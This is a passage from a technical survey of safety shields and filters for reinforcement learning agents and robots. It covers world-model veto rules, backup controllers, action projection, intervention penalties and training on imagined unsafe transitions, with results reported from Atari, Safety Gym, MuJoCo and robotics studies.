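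AMBS runs the simulation 512 times for each decision. The target is a risk of at most Δ = 10% that a violation occurs within the horizon. Since the rollouts give only an estimate of this risk, AMBS subtracts a margin of ε = 9 percentage points from the limit, based on a statistical bound on the sampling error. An action passes only if at least 1 − Δ + ε = 99% of the rollouts are safe, so at most 5 of the 512 may be unsafe. After a veto, a separate policy trained to minimise costs chooses the action.

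This makes the check much stricter than a 10% limit on risk. Even with a perfect model, an action with a true risk of 2% would fail about 94% of the time. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* considers applying the margin in the other direction, which would pass any action with at least 81% safe rollouts. That would avoid most false vetoes but pass some actions whose risk is above 10%. The paper uses the stricter version.

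### What AMBS achieved in Atari games

Goodall and Belardinelli trained agents on five Atari games for 10 million steps each. The safety rules came from the earlier study of bounded prescience shields. In Kung-Fu Master, for example, the agent must not lose energy or a life, and in the racing game Enduro it must not crash. The table gives total violations during training. The adaptive penalty column is for a version of DreamerV3 without vetoes that penalises violations with a weight that adjusts during training. Rainbow is an agent without a world model.

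| Game | DreamerV3 | With AMBS | With adaptive penalty | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 16,802 | 24,019 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 359,018 | did not converge |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 174,217 | 108,000 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 567,559 | 612,762 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 64,679 | 67,101 |

AMBS reduced violations in all five games, by 97% in Kung-Fu Master but by only 21% in Enduro. Rainbow had fewer violations than AMBS in Enduro, even though it has no safety mechanism. Goodall and Belardinelli could not explain this, but suggest that DreamerV3 may not suit the game.

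Each number comes from a single training run, so a reduction of 21% could be due to chance, though a reduction of 97% is unlikely to be. The adaptive penalty also gave erratic results. In Kung-Fu Master, it led to a third more violations than using no safety mechanism.

The game scores warrant even more caution. AMBS raised the best score in Seaquest from 4,860 to 145,550, whereas the earlier system in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* lowered it from 11,400 to 7,040. The two experiments used different versions of Dreamer and slightly different safety rules, and each was a single run.

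AMBS matched or improved DreamerV3's score in every game except Enduro, where it was two points lower. Goodall and Belardinelli think this is because the safety rules and the reward mostly favour the same behaviour. An agent that avoids being hit survives longer and scores more. In many real tasks, safety and reward don't align this well, since the fastest route may go through a hazard.

### When safety and reward conflict

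In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) tested the method on Safety Gym tasks, where the two do conflict. In these simulated tasks, a vehicle drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazardous areas. The agent sees only camera images, and its actions are continuous forces. The horizon, number of rollouts and threshold were the same as for Atari.

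AMBS alone gave highly variable returns. Goodall and Belardinelli suspect that its two policies conflicted, with the main policy, trained only on reward, repeatedly proposing the direct route through a hazard and the safety layer repeatedly vetoing it and braking. The policy check can prevent the violation here, but it cannot find a way around the hazard, so the vehicle would not get past it.

Their remedy is to let the main policy learn about costs as well. The simplest version subtracts the expected cost from the return that the policy learns to maximise. Over five runs per task, combining this with vetoes reduced violations by 43% to 63% compared with DreamerV3 trained with an adaptive penalty and no vetoes, but average returns were also 10% to 33% lower. On the easiest task, violations in a million steps fell from about 25,000 to 9,400, or roughly nine per thousand-step episode.

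The simple penalty also appeared to become unstable when training continued for 10 million steps, while two penalties with more elaborate designs remained stable. These results are stronger evidence than the Atari results because they come from repeated runs. They support combining vetoes with a cost-aware policy, but they are not evidence for vetoes alone.

### Ranking candidate actions for robots

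In 2026, several robotics groups used the same kind of simulation to choose between actions. Many robots now run vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and an instruction into a short sequence of movements. Sampling such a network several times gives several candidate sequences. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes the basic method: a world model predicts the outcome of each candidate, and the system executes the one with the best prediction, without retraining the robot's policy.

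The systems differ in what they predict. *WAtcher* (2026) generates future camera images for a candidate and uses them to estimate the risk of each step and of the whole sequence. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) predicts compressed states instead and uses a decoder to identify the unsafe set.

Unlike a plain veto, ranking supplies a replacement action. But the best of several bad candidates may still be dangerous, so a robot also needs a limit on what it will execute. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) handles ranking and limits separately. A learned model simulates 16 candidates over two seconds and scores them by predicted progress, risk and uncertainty. A handwritten shield then removes any candidate that breaks a physical limit, whatever its score. One of the shield's tests is a recoverability check, which determines whether the robot could still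 brake safely after the part of the sequence it is about to execute.

They tested the parts separately and together on simulated manipulation tasks, with 600 attempts for each version.

| Version | Task completed | Collision | Robot stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate, no checks | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| Handwritten shield only | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| Learned ranking only | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| Ranking and shield | 62% | 3% | 9% |

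Learned ranking alone halved the collision rate, but the handwritten shield reduced it much further. Adding the ranking to the shield made little difference to collisions but raised the task success rate by seven percentage points, a statistically significant gain. The combination also succeeded three points more often than ranking alone, but that difference was not significant. An ideal selector that knew the real outcome of every candidate would have completed 74% of the tasks with 1% collisions, so better predictions could still help considerably.

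The learned collision predictor missed 14% of collisions, while a version without the candidate action as input missed 20%. Much of the predictor's accuracy therefore seems to come from recognising dangerous scenes, and less from predicting what a particular action would cause. Recognising a dangerous scene can justify caution, but it does not help to choose between candidate actions, since they all start from the same scene.

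*World Action Planner* (2026) directly measured how reliably a world model's predictions rank candidate actions. For 50 groups of candidates in each of three settings, a vision-language model picked the best candidate twice, once from predicted outcomes and once from the true simulator's outcomes. With an existing world model called Ctrl-World, the two choices agreed in 52% of groups for new combinations of familiar tasks, 64% for new room layouts and 44% for entirely new tasks. *World Action Planner* reports better agreement for its own world model. The test did not measure how much worse the outcomes were when the choices differed, and a different choice does little harm if the two candidates are almost equally good.

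### Choosing the horizon, the number of rollouts and the threshold

The horizon has to cover the time between a mistake and the violation it causes. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, one test environment contains a crossroads where the more rewarding route is less safe. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the agent preferred the less safe route. AMBS's 30-step horizon would be too short for such a task.

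A longer horizon also makes the model more likely to predict a violation that would never happen. AMBS's 99% rule vetoes a perfectly safe action more often than not if the model makes such a prediction in just over 1% of rollouts. With 15 steps per rollout, that is one false prediction in about 1,350 simulated steps.

The right threshold depends on the horizon. A policy with a 0.1% chance of a violation at each step has a 1.5% chance over 15 steps and a 3% chance over 30. With a threshold of 2%, the safety layer would usually allow this policy's actions at the shorter horizon and veto them at the longer one. The threshold can also change during training. In the grid tasks for latent shielding, He and colleagues lowered it from 0.5 to 0.125, so the layer became stricter as the model improved.

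The number of rollouts determines how much p̂ varies by chance. In the cliff task, latent shielding used 10 rollouts and a threshold of 0.15, so it vetoed an action when two or more rollouts were unsafe. With a perfect model, this rule would pass an action with a 30% risk about 15% of the time and veto an action with a 5% risk about 9% of the time. More rollouts reduce both error rates but don't correct errors in the model, since it generates all the rollouts.

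Computing time limits all these choices. AMBS needs 512 × 15 = 7,680 model steps for one decision. A graphics processor can run many rollouts in parallel, but a moving robot, unlike an Atari emulator, cannot be paused until they finish. On the robot's own computer, Zhong and colleagues measured 78 milliseconds to process the camera images and 31 milliseconds to simulate each candidate. A full decision between 16 candidates typically took 590 milliseconds, which allows fewer than two decisions per second. A more powerful computer on a local network reduced this to 165 milliseconds, but 0.4% of decisions missed the 300-millisecond deadline.

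Zhong and colleagues therefore keep the learned ranking out of the robot's fast control loop. The robot uses the latest available ranking without waiting for a new one, while the handwritten shield checks every action in 14 milliseconds. This works because the shield does not depend on the learned model. If a safety layer relies only on the learned model, the robot has to wait for the model's rollouts to finish before it acts.

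*DreamAvoid* (2026) saves computation by simulating less often. The robot normally executes its policy's actions directly. The system generates and evaluates alternatives only when a separate trigger predicts the start of a critical phase, when mistakes are most likely to matter. If the trigger misses that phase, the system runs no simulation, so even an accurate world model cannot help.

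## What happens after a veto

After a veto, the safety layer has to supply another action, because an agent such as a moving car cannot skip a time step. The veto achieves nothing if the replacement is also dangerous, and the agent may stay in front of the hazard indefinitely if the replacement is safe but unhelpful. Methods for choosing the replacement differ mainly in how much they assume about the environment.

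### A random or next-ranked action

The simplest method draws random actions until one passes the check. It assumes only that the layer can check any action and that at least one will pass. This takes little compute when the agent has five possible actions. If the actions are continuous and only 1% of them are safe, it takes 100 draws on average. At AMBS's 7,680 model steps per check, one decision would take 768,000 model steps. The method also picks among safe actions without regard to the agent's goal.

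Ranking the candidate actions uses what the agent has learned. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list, and the shield executes the first safe action on it. The bounded prescience shield uses the agent's ranking in the same way. According to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, one drawback is that the designer must fix the length of such a list in advance.

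Neither method helps in a state where no action passes. To avoid such states, the layer must check that an action leaves a safe continuation before allowing it.

### The nearest action predicted safe

Continuous actions allow a more precise correction, which changes the proposed action only as much as safety requires. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, found a formula for this correction by using a very simple learned model. It predicts only a safety signal c, a measured quantity such as a temperature that must not exceed a limit C:

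c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)ᵀa.

A small neural network computes g(s), the sensitivity of the signal to each component of the action. For a proposed action a₀, the layer looks for the action a that minimises

½‖a − a₀‖² subject to c(s) + g(s)ᵀa ≤ C.

If a₀ already satisfies the limit, it is the solution. Otherwise the solution lies exactly on the limit, and the method of Lagrange multipliers finds it. Setting the derivative of ½‖a − a₀‖² + λ(c + gᵀa − C) with respect to a to zero gives a = a₀ − λg. Substituting this into c + gᵀa = C gives

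λ = (c + gᵀa₀ − C) / (gᵀg).

The numerator is the amount by which the proposed action would exceed the limit. If it is negative, the layer sets λ to 0 and leaves the action unchanged.

Suppose the signal is 0.8, the limit is 1, the sensitivity is 0.5 and the agent proposes an action of 1. The predicted signal is 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3, which is 0.3 above the limit. So λ = 0.3/0.25 = 1.2, and the corrected action is 1 − 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.4. This brings the predicted signal down to the limit, 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1. The correction takes a few arithmetic operations and no rollouts.

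Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without crossing the boundaries of its region. They fitted the model to 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. With the layer, none of the ten training runs per task produced a violation in the evaluation episodes. This result excludes the random episodes used to fit the model, which ended whenever the object crossed a boundary. Agents that received penalties near the boundaries instead of the layer kept committing violations at all six penalty margins tried. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target, because crashes kept ending the other agents' episodes early.

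When Dalal and colleagues collected data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, the model predicted the signal more accurately but the safety layer performed worse. They concluded that varied data mattered more than a low prediction error.

The method's main limitation is that it looks only one step ahead. In the earlier car example, a one-step check would allow the acceleration that makes the crash unavoidable. Dalal and colleagues compensate by setting the limit a little inside the real boundary. For the spaceship, the margin is 0.05 on each side of a corridor of width 1. A fixed margin is enough only up to a certain speed, because stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed.

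The equation also predicts no change in the signal when the action is zero. This is right for the ball, whose action sets its velocity, but not for a spaceship already coasting towards a wall. The corrected action may also be physically impossible. If the signal in the example were 1.6, returning it to 1 in a single step would require an action of −1.2, which is outside the range of a motor limited to actions between −1 and 1.

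The formula also assumes that at most one limit needs a correction at a time. The layer calculates λ for every limit but applies only the largest. Suppose an action has two components, with limits of 0.5 and 0.6, and the agent proposes (1, 1). The two values of λ are 0.5 and 0.4, so the layer corrects only the first component and executes (0.5, 1), which breaks the second limit. A robot heading into a corner could face this problem. Dalal and colleagues saw no trouble at corners in their tasks, and suggest combining several limits into one signal, such as the distance to the nearest wall. A general optimisation program can handle several limits at once, but it takes more computation.

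### A backup policy trained to minimise cost

Avoiding an accident may take a sequence of actions, such as braking and then steering around an obstacle. A backup policy can carry out such a sequence. AMBS trains one inside its world model to minimise predicted costs, so the engineer does not have to design an escape manoeuvre.

A trained backup policy may be unable to recover from the state in which it takes over. AMBS simulates what the main policy would do, so its check does not test the backup policy. A veto could therefore come too late for the backup policy to prevent a violation, or much earlier than necessary.

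### A backup controller with a verified safe region

Goodall's recovery-based shielding closes this gap by simulating the backup before allowing the agent's action. It assumes the engineer supplies a simple backup controller and an invariant set, a safe region where the controller keeps the system once it enters, as long as disturbances stay within known bounds. For a cart balancing a pole, the controller pushes the cart in proportion to how far the cart and pole are from rest, and the region contains states where the pole is close to upright.

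The agent may leave this region as long as the controller can bring it back. At each time step the shield does the following:

1. It uses the Gaussian process models to predict the result of the proposed action, followed by up to N steps of the backup controller.
2. For each step it calculates an ellipsoid, a region around the predicted state that should contain the real one with high probability.
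3. It allows the proposed action if every ellipsoid lies within the safety limits and the last one lies inside the invariant set. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

The agent starts inside the invariant set, where the backup controller is safe. The shield allows an action only after confirming that the controller can return the system to the set afterwards. If the next proposed action fails this check, the controller can carry out the return already confirmed. This holds for any agent policy, including any neural network.

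Each confirmation is only probable. If the probability that it is wrong at step t is at most εₜ, the probability of staying safe for a whole episode is at least

1 − (ε₀ + ε₁ + … + ε_T).

With a per-step risk εₜ of 0.01%, the probability of completing an episode without a violation is about 98% for 200 steps and 90% for 1,000. Confirming such a small risk by sampling with 99% confidence would take about 46,000 rollouts without a violation. Goodall's formulas avoid sampling, so a smaller εₜ makes the ellipsoids larger but requires no extra rollouts. The calculation is still slow, taking 1.7 seconds with a 20-step horizon on the cart-pole task, compared with 36 seconds for 5,000 samples.

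The bound also depends on several assumptions. The real dynamics must be smooth, so that small changes in state or action have limited effects. The Gaussian processes must be calibrated, so that the real outcome differs from the prediction by at most a known multiple of the predicted uncertainty. If this holds with probability 1 − δ, so does the bound. The distribution of predicted states must also be close to Gaussian at every step. Goodall tested this last assumption by sampling. The cart-pole predictions mostly passed, but those in one obstacle-avoidance task failed at every step from 12 to 20. The failures may be harmless, because a test with 5,000 samples detects even small departures from a Gaussian.

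The assumption about the backup controller is harder to meet. Goodall describes the dynamics as unknown but derived the controllers from the equations of the simulated environments. For a real machine, an engineer would need to derive a trustworthy controller from an approximate physical model or get one some other way.

The table compares average returns at the end of training, with the probability of a safe episode in brackets. Dynamic model predictive shielding (DMPS) also checks for recovery, but it used the exact dynamics and ran in an easier environment without noise. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian have no shield or dynamics model, and only try to keep the average cost within a limit.

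| Task | Gaussian process shield | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balance only | 200 (100%) | 200 (100%) | 200 (100%) | 188 (91%) |
| Cart-pole, reach a target speed | 31 (100%) | 65 (100%) | 152 (98%) | 171 (81%) |
| Mountain car | 91 (100%) | 81 (100%) | −30 (99.5%) | 73 (88%) |
| Second obstacle task | 23 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 15 (94%) | 34 (0%) |
| Hopper | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

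Goodall's shield reached 100% safety on all ten tasks, and on seven it had the highest or joint-highest return among the methods that were always safe. Each result is an average of five runs, and some differences are small compared with the variation between runs. This safety can reduce return. On the second cart-pole task, CPO's return was about five times the shield's, but CPO failed in 2% of episodes.

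Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot, described by 11 state variables, that should hop forward without falling. It earns one point for each step it stays upright, plus a bonus for moving forward. Goodall could find only a tiny invariant set for its backup controller, so the shield classified almost every state as unrecoverable and intervened at every step, and the learned policy never controlled the robot. The robot never fell and collected all 1,000 points for staying upright, but it earned no bonus for hopping. A table of violations alone would not show that the shield met its safety requirement by preventing the agent from doing the task.

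### Learning the backup policy and following rules with memory

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a backup policy alongside the main one, so it does not need a ready-made controller. It allows a proposed action if the backup policy could take over afterward with a low enough risk of violation.

The backup policy receives a cost of 1 for a violation, however late it occurs, so its expected cost is the probability that a violation ever happens. With ordinary discounting, a distant violation would count for less than an immediate one, and the policy might learn to delay violations instead of preventing them.

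RECREG can also enforce rules that depend on the past. In the submarine game Seaquest, one of its rules requires the agent to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A single game image does not show how much time remains, so RECREG keeps count with a 31-state automaton, a simple machine that changes state as events happen. Combining the automaton's state with the game's state turns the rule into an ordinary set of unsafe states, which RECREG can check as usual.

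The system has three modes for small environments whose states it can list. The exact mode knows the transition probabilities, the model-based mode estimates them from counts, and the model-free mode learns the risk of each action directly. For the model-based mode, Goodall and Belardinelli prove a high-probability safety guarantee once the agent has tried every action in every state about

(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ)

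times, up to a constant factor. H is the horizon, ε′ is the error allowed in the estimated risk, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With a horizon of 10, an error of 1% and 100 states, the first two factors alone come to 100 million visits to each state and action. The guarantee would therefore arrive long after a real robot needed it.

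RECREG did much better in experiments than one would expect from this number. Over ten runs per task, it reached the required safety probability in almost all the small environments, and most of the shortfalls were in the larger ones. Goodall and Belardinelli compared it with Recovery RL, an earlier method that also learns a backup policy but judges actions by the combined risk of the main and backup policies. If the main policy is risky, such a method can veto actions from which the backup could still recover.

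Dividing the allowed risk among the steps of an episode is difficult. Equal shares are simple, but a 1% risk spread over 1,000 steps leaves 0.001% per step, which usually makes the shield too strict. Subtracting the full predicted future risk from the total after each action would count the same danger repeatedly. RECREG can instead subtract only the risk of an immediate violation and carry the rest forward.

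For image-based tasks, RECREG uses the DreamerV3 world model to simulate the proposed action followed by the backup policy. In five runs on Seaquest, it earned higher returns than AMBS and a version of DreamerV3 with penalties, while keeping the violation rate low. The formal guarantees carry over only if the world model is accurate enough. One of the two Seaquest rules was an easy test because it matched good play so closely that DreamerV3 rarely broke it even without protection.

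### Planning the replacement

A backup controller can keep the agent safe but leave it stuck in front of an obstacle. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* addresses this by using the agent's model to plan the replacement action.

The method works in environments with finitely many states and actions, where the agent keeps a table of Q-values, its estimates of the return from each action in each state. When the agent's plan fails a safety check within N steps, the shield copies the Q-values for nearby states. It then simulates actions in the model, replaces any unsafe ones with those of a given fallback controller, and updates the copy with the results. The agent chooses its next action from the updated copy. If that action is unsafe, the fallback controller replaces it. Safety therefore depends on the fallback controller and a correct description of possible transitions,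 while planning affects only how well the agent does the task.

In one test, new obstacles blocked the route the agent had learned through a small grid. A shield that replaced unsafe moves with stopping left the agent stuck. With N = 1, the planning shield found a way around without retraining, and its paths averaged 6% longer than the shortest possible. Each step took 1.15 seconds, compared with 0.72 seconds for an agent retrained in the new environment. With N = 0, the agent moved in a loop because it could not see far enough to find the detour.

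Stopping was better in a second test, where a closed gate opened at the third time step. With the simple shield, the agent waited and then took the shortest path. Its paths were about 6% longer with the planning shield, which treats obstacles as fixed and so could not account for the gate opening. If the gate had stayed closed, waiting would have left the agent stuck.

### Crediting the proposed or the executed action

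After a veto, the record of that time step contains both the action the agent proposed and the action the safety layer executed. The dynamics model has to learn from the executed action, but the policy can learn from either.

Crediting the proposed action treats the safety layer as part of the environment. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how this changes the transition probabilities. A safe action keeps its original probabilities T(s, a, s′). For every unsafe action, they become

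T_r(s, s′) = Σ_ã π_r(ã | s) · T(s, ã, s′),

where π_r(ã | s) is the probability that the layer picks ã as the replacement. The right-hand side does not contain a, so all vetoed actions in a state have the same consequences. The agent is still solving a Markov decision process, and a standard algorithm keeps its theoretical guarantees as long as the safety layer stays fixed. If the layer's model is still improving, the environment appears to change during training.

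*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) explains that on-policy algorithms, which learn only from actions chosen by the current policy, must record the action the agent proposed. Off-policy algorithms can learn from other actions too, so they can instead record the executed action and treat the safety layer as an expert. The agent then learns what the executed action leads to, but nothing about the action it proposed. If it overestimates the proposed action's value, it may keep proposing it.

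RECREG credits the executed action with the real result and gives the rejected action a value of zero, the lowest possible value when rewards cannot be negative. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that crediting only the proposed action, as Recovery RL does, is not enough. Early in training, a poor safety layer may allow dangerous actions that earn high rewards, and the policy can get stuck proposing them. A zero value corrects this quickly, but it also lowers the value of a safe action that the layer vetoes by mistake.

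The nearest-action correction can also result in the same reward for different unsafe proposals. In the worked example, proposals of 0.5, 1 and 3 all become 0.4, so the agent gets no indication that 0.5 was closer to being safe than 3. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing and compare its effects in two designs.

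In the first design, the correction is part of the environment. The agent's critic, which estimates the value of proposed actions, has to learn that the value is the same for every proposal above 0.4. In the second, the correction is the last layer of the policy network, and training calculates how a change in the proposed action would change the executed one. For the formula of Dalal and colleagues, the answer during a correction is the matrix

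I − ggᵀ/(gᵀg),

where I is the identity matrix. This matrix removes any change in the direction of g, the direction that matters for safety. With a single action component it is zero, so training receives no signal at all from that step.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable values are the same in both designs. In their experiments, however, aliasing did more harm when the correction was inside the policy. With a suitable penalty, that design could match or outperform the other, even when the other also had a penalty.

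### Penalising the intervention

A penalty gives the agent the information that aliasing removes. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract an amount that grows with the size of the correction:

r′ = r − α‖a_proposed − a_executed‖².

In the worked example, the penalty is 0.36α for a proposal of 1 and 6.76α for a proposal of 3, so the agent can reduce it by moving its proposal towards 0.4. A constant penalty would be the same for both, so the agent could not learn from it which way to move. The squared correction worked best among the penalties that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried. It is less informative when a backup controller takes over completely, because the controller's action may be far from a proposal that was only slightly unsafe.

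With an ideal filter, the penalty need not lower the best achievable return, because the agent can propose the corrected action itself and get the same result without a penalty. In practice, the choice of α affects what the agent learns, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that the final policy may still propose unsafe actions. Under a penalty, the agent also learns to avoid actions that the filter blocks by mistake. When the filter uses a learned model, heavy penalties early in training, before the model is accurate, could therefore discourage useful actions.

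Without a penalty, the agent may come to depend on the filter. Goodall's system is an example, although it trains the policy on unshielded rollouts in the Gaussian process models rather than on filtered experience. It cuts off the reward after the first predicted violation, but some of the resulting policies were still unsafe without the shield at the end of training. This dependence is acceptable if the filter always stays in place, but not if the engineer plans to remove it to save computation.

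Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested filtering during training in simulation and on a small quadrotor drone. Their filter used a known approximate model with bounded errors, so the results do not include the errors of a model still being learned. They combined filtering with penalties and began each episode only from states where the filter could find a safe course of action. Together, these three changes eliminated violations during training and let the agent learn from less experience.

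A drone trained with the safety filter flew more smoothly and followed its path better than one trained without it when the filter was on after training. The second drone followed its path poorly because its controller had not learned to allow for the filter's corrections. Such a controller can repeatedly push against a limit while the filter pushes back, which causes jerky movements known as chattering.

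*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports similar results for a simulated drifting car. The filter made large corrections at first, and some early episodes still ended because the car strayed too far from its path. As training continued, the agent needed fewer corrections and learned faster than an agent without the filter.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that filtering does not limit what the agent eventually achieves if the filter is permissive enough. In its experiments, agents trained with two different filters performed as well as or better than unconstrained agents, and on a navigation task they earned substantially more reward than CPO. Permissiveness is essential. The Hopper shield blocked every action the agent proposed, so no amount of training could have taught the robot to hop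 with that shield in place.

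## Generating synthetic unsafe transitions and teaching the agent from them

A penalty for interventions lets the agent learn which actions the safety layer replaces, but not what those actions would have led to. The learned dynamics model can predict those outcomes. If it predicts that accelerating towards a wall ends in a collision, the system can store the prediction as a synthetic unsafe transition and train the agent on it, much as if the collision had happened.

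### How to make an imagined accident

In the earlier example, a car is 8 units from a wall and moving at speed 3. Suppose the real car braked and stopped safely. The system copies the recorded starting state and uses the model to simulate accelerating once and then braking fully, which gives distances of 4, 1 and −1. This produces three synthetic transitions, the last a collision, without putting the real car at risk. The designer has to choose the start state, the actions, the rollout length, the labels and how to store the results.

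Most systems start synthetic rollouts from states the agent has visited. These states are known to be possible, and a short rollout from one of them can reach an accident that would take hundreds of error-prone model steps from the beginning of an episode. But if a robot has never been near the stairs, a ten-step rollout will not reach them. A system can instead invent the start state, which gives access to any part of the environment but may produce impossible situations. Designers training a filter can also favour start states close to danger.

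The actions can come from the agent's current policy, so that the rollouts show the mistakes it would make now, but the rollouts contain fewer accidents as the policy improves. Random actions give more variety but rarely produce accidents that require a particular sequence of moves. A deliberate search for the actions with the worst predicted outcome finds danger fastest, though it may also find errors in the model. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a safety critic trained only on data from a cautious policy. Because the data had too little variety, the critic seldom learned to judge the riskier actions that a task policy proposes, which are the ones a safety layer has to assess.

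Rollout length involves the same trade-off as the horizon of a safety check. The labels come from the engineer's rule, a learned classifier or a person. Synthetic transitions are usually stored separately, so that the dynamics model never trains on its own predictions and the designer can set the ratio of real to synthetic data in each training batch.

Vetoed actions are another possible source of synthetic unsafe transitions. The safety layer has already simulated the proposed action, so the system could store the state, action and predicted outcome with almost no extra computation. This is a design variant, not an established method. The closest published case is *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where the agent receives a reward of −100 for each blocked action and updates its value estimate for that action without executing it. The method does not store a predicted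 next state. This feedback improved learning, whereas agents trained behind a shield without it failed to learn the safety constraints.

A system that stored a synthetic transition for the vetoed action would have to keep it separate from the real outcome, which results from the replacement action. False vetoes would also be hard to correct, because the agent never tries the blocked action and so never collects evidence that it was safe.

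### Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization

The standard early example is Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), which Thomas and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. It has no veto, so the agent's safety depends entirely on what it learns from real and imagined violations. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The agent takes random actions to collect initial data, which go into a store of real transitions.
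2. It runs an episode with its current policy and adds the transitions to this store. The system refits an ensemble of Gaussian networks to the real data.
3. The system calculates a penalty C from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far.
4. It draws start states from the real store and runs the model forward for ten steps, with the current policy choosing the actions and a randomly chosen network predicting each step. The results go into a second store.
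5. It updates the agent's critic and policy on batches that are 10% real and 90% imagined, then returns to step 2.

SMBPO treats unsafe states as absorbing. Once the agent enters one, it stays there and receives a reward of −C at every step, whatever it does. The value of an unsafe state is therefore −C(1 + γ + γ² + …) = −C/(1 − γ), so SMBPO does not need to simulate anything after the violation.

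The penalty has to be large enough that no reward collected before an accident can make the accident worthwhile. Suppose an unsafe action leads to a violation within H steps. At best, the agent earns the highest reward r_max for H steps and −C from then on, so its return is at most

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ).

A safe action leaves the agent in a state from which it can avoid violations forever. Even if it then earns only the lowest reward r_min at every step, its return is r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is therefore always better if

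r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H < r_min,

which rearranges to

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 when H = 10. The agent can earn a discounted reward of at most 9.6 before the violation, and a penalty of 0.11 at every step afterward has a discounted total that cancels it. When H = 200, C must exceed about 6.5, because the agent has more time to collect rewards and discounting reduces the penalty to 13% of its size.

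Many simulated robots earn a fixed bonus for every step they stay upright, which acts as a hidden safety penalty because a robot that falls loses all its future bonuses. In the formula, adding a bonus b to every reward leaves r_max − r_min unchanged and lowers the required C by b. Thomas and colleagues removed the bonus from their tasks so that the reward would not already encode the safety objective.

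The derivation assumes a deterministic environment. When outcomes are random, discounting can favour the riskier of two actions. For example, one action might have a 9.9% risk of an immediate violation and another a 10% risk of a violation ten steps later. With γ = 0.99, the later risk counts as only 9.0%, so a larger penalty makes the riskier action look better. An appendix by Thomas and colleagues sketches an extension to random environments, but its formula requires qγ^H > p, where p is the minimum risk that makes an action irrecoverable and q is the minimum probability that the violation then occurs within H steps. They note that q cannot exceed p, so the condition never holds.

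Their safety proof for learned models assumes the worst next state that a calibrated model allows. The algorithm they tested averages over the ensemble instead, because the worst-case version was too cautious and hindered exploration.

They tested SMBPO on four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The one-legged Hopper, the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid must move forward without falling over, and the two-legged Cheetah must run without its head touching the ground. The comparison methods were:

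- MBPO, the same algorithm with C = 0, both with and without the bonus for staying upright.
- Recovery RL, in a version without a dynamics model.
- Three other methods without a dynamics model: Lagrangian relaxation and reward constrained policy optimization, which penalise risk, and the safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues.

Thomas and colleagues plot return against the running total of violations, averaged over five runs, but do not list the totals. The curves show that SMBPO matched or exceeded the returns of the model-free methods with far fewer violations. MBPO learned about as quickly as SMBPO but had more violations. Because the two algorithms differ only in the penalty, this is the clearest evidence that the penalty matters. Raising C reduced violations further but slowed learning.

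SMBPO still had accidents during training. It had a rule for recognising violations from the start, but had to learn the dynamics from real episodes, some of which ended in falls. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* later kept the given rule and the imagined rollouts, and also used them to train a safety layer.

### Searching for danger and asking a person

Often no rule exists for recognising a violation, but a person would know one on sight. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method for such cases. It generates hypothetical behaviour, has a person label each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and trains an ensemble of classifiers on the labels. The classifiers provide the reward for an agent that plans its actions in the learned model.

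To find informative behaviour, ReQueST searches for a trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the learned model and λ sets how realistic it must be. The method uses four versions of J, each of which produces a different kind of question:

- High disagreement between the classifiers, which finds behaviour they cannot yet judge.
- High predicted reward, which reveals behaviour that the classifiers wrongly consider good.
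- Low predicted reward, which adds examples of danger that would be rare in ordinary data.
- A large distance from behaviour that the person has already labelled.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a two-dimensional navigation task in which the agent started far from a trap during training and close to it during testing. ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe state correctly without visiting any, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents trained on labels for real trajectories never learned about the trap and failed in 75% of test episodes.

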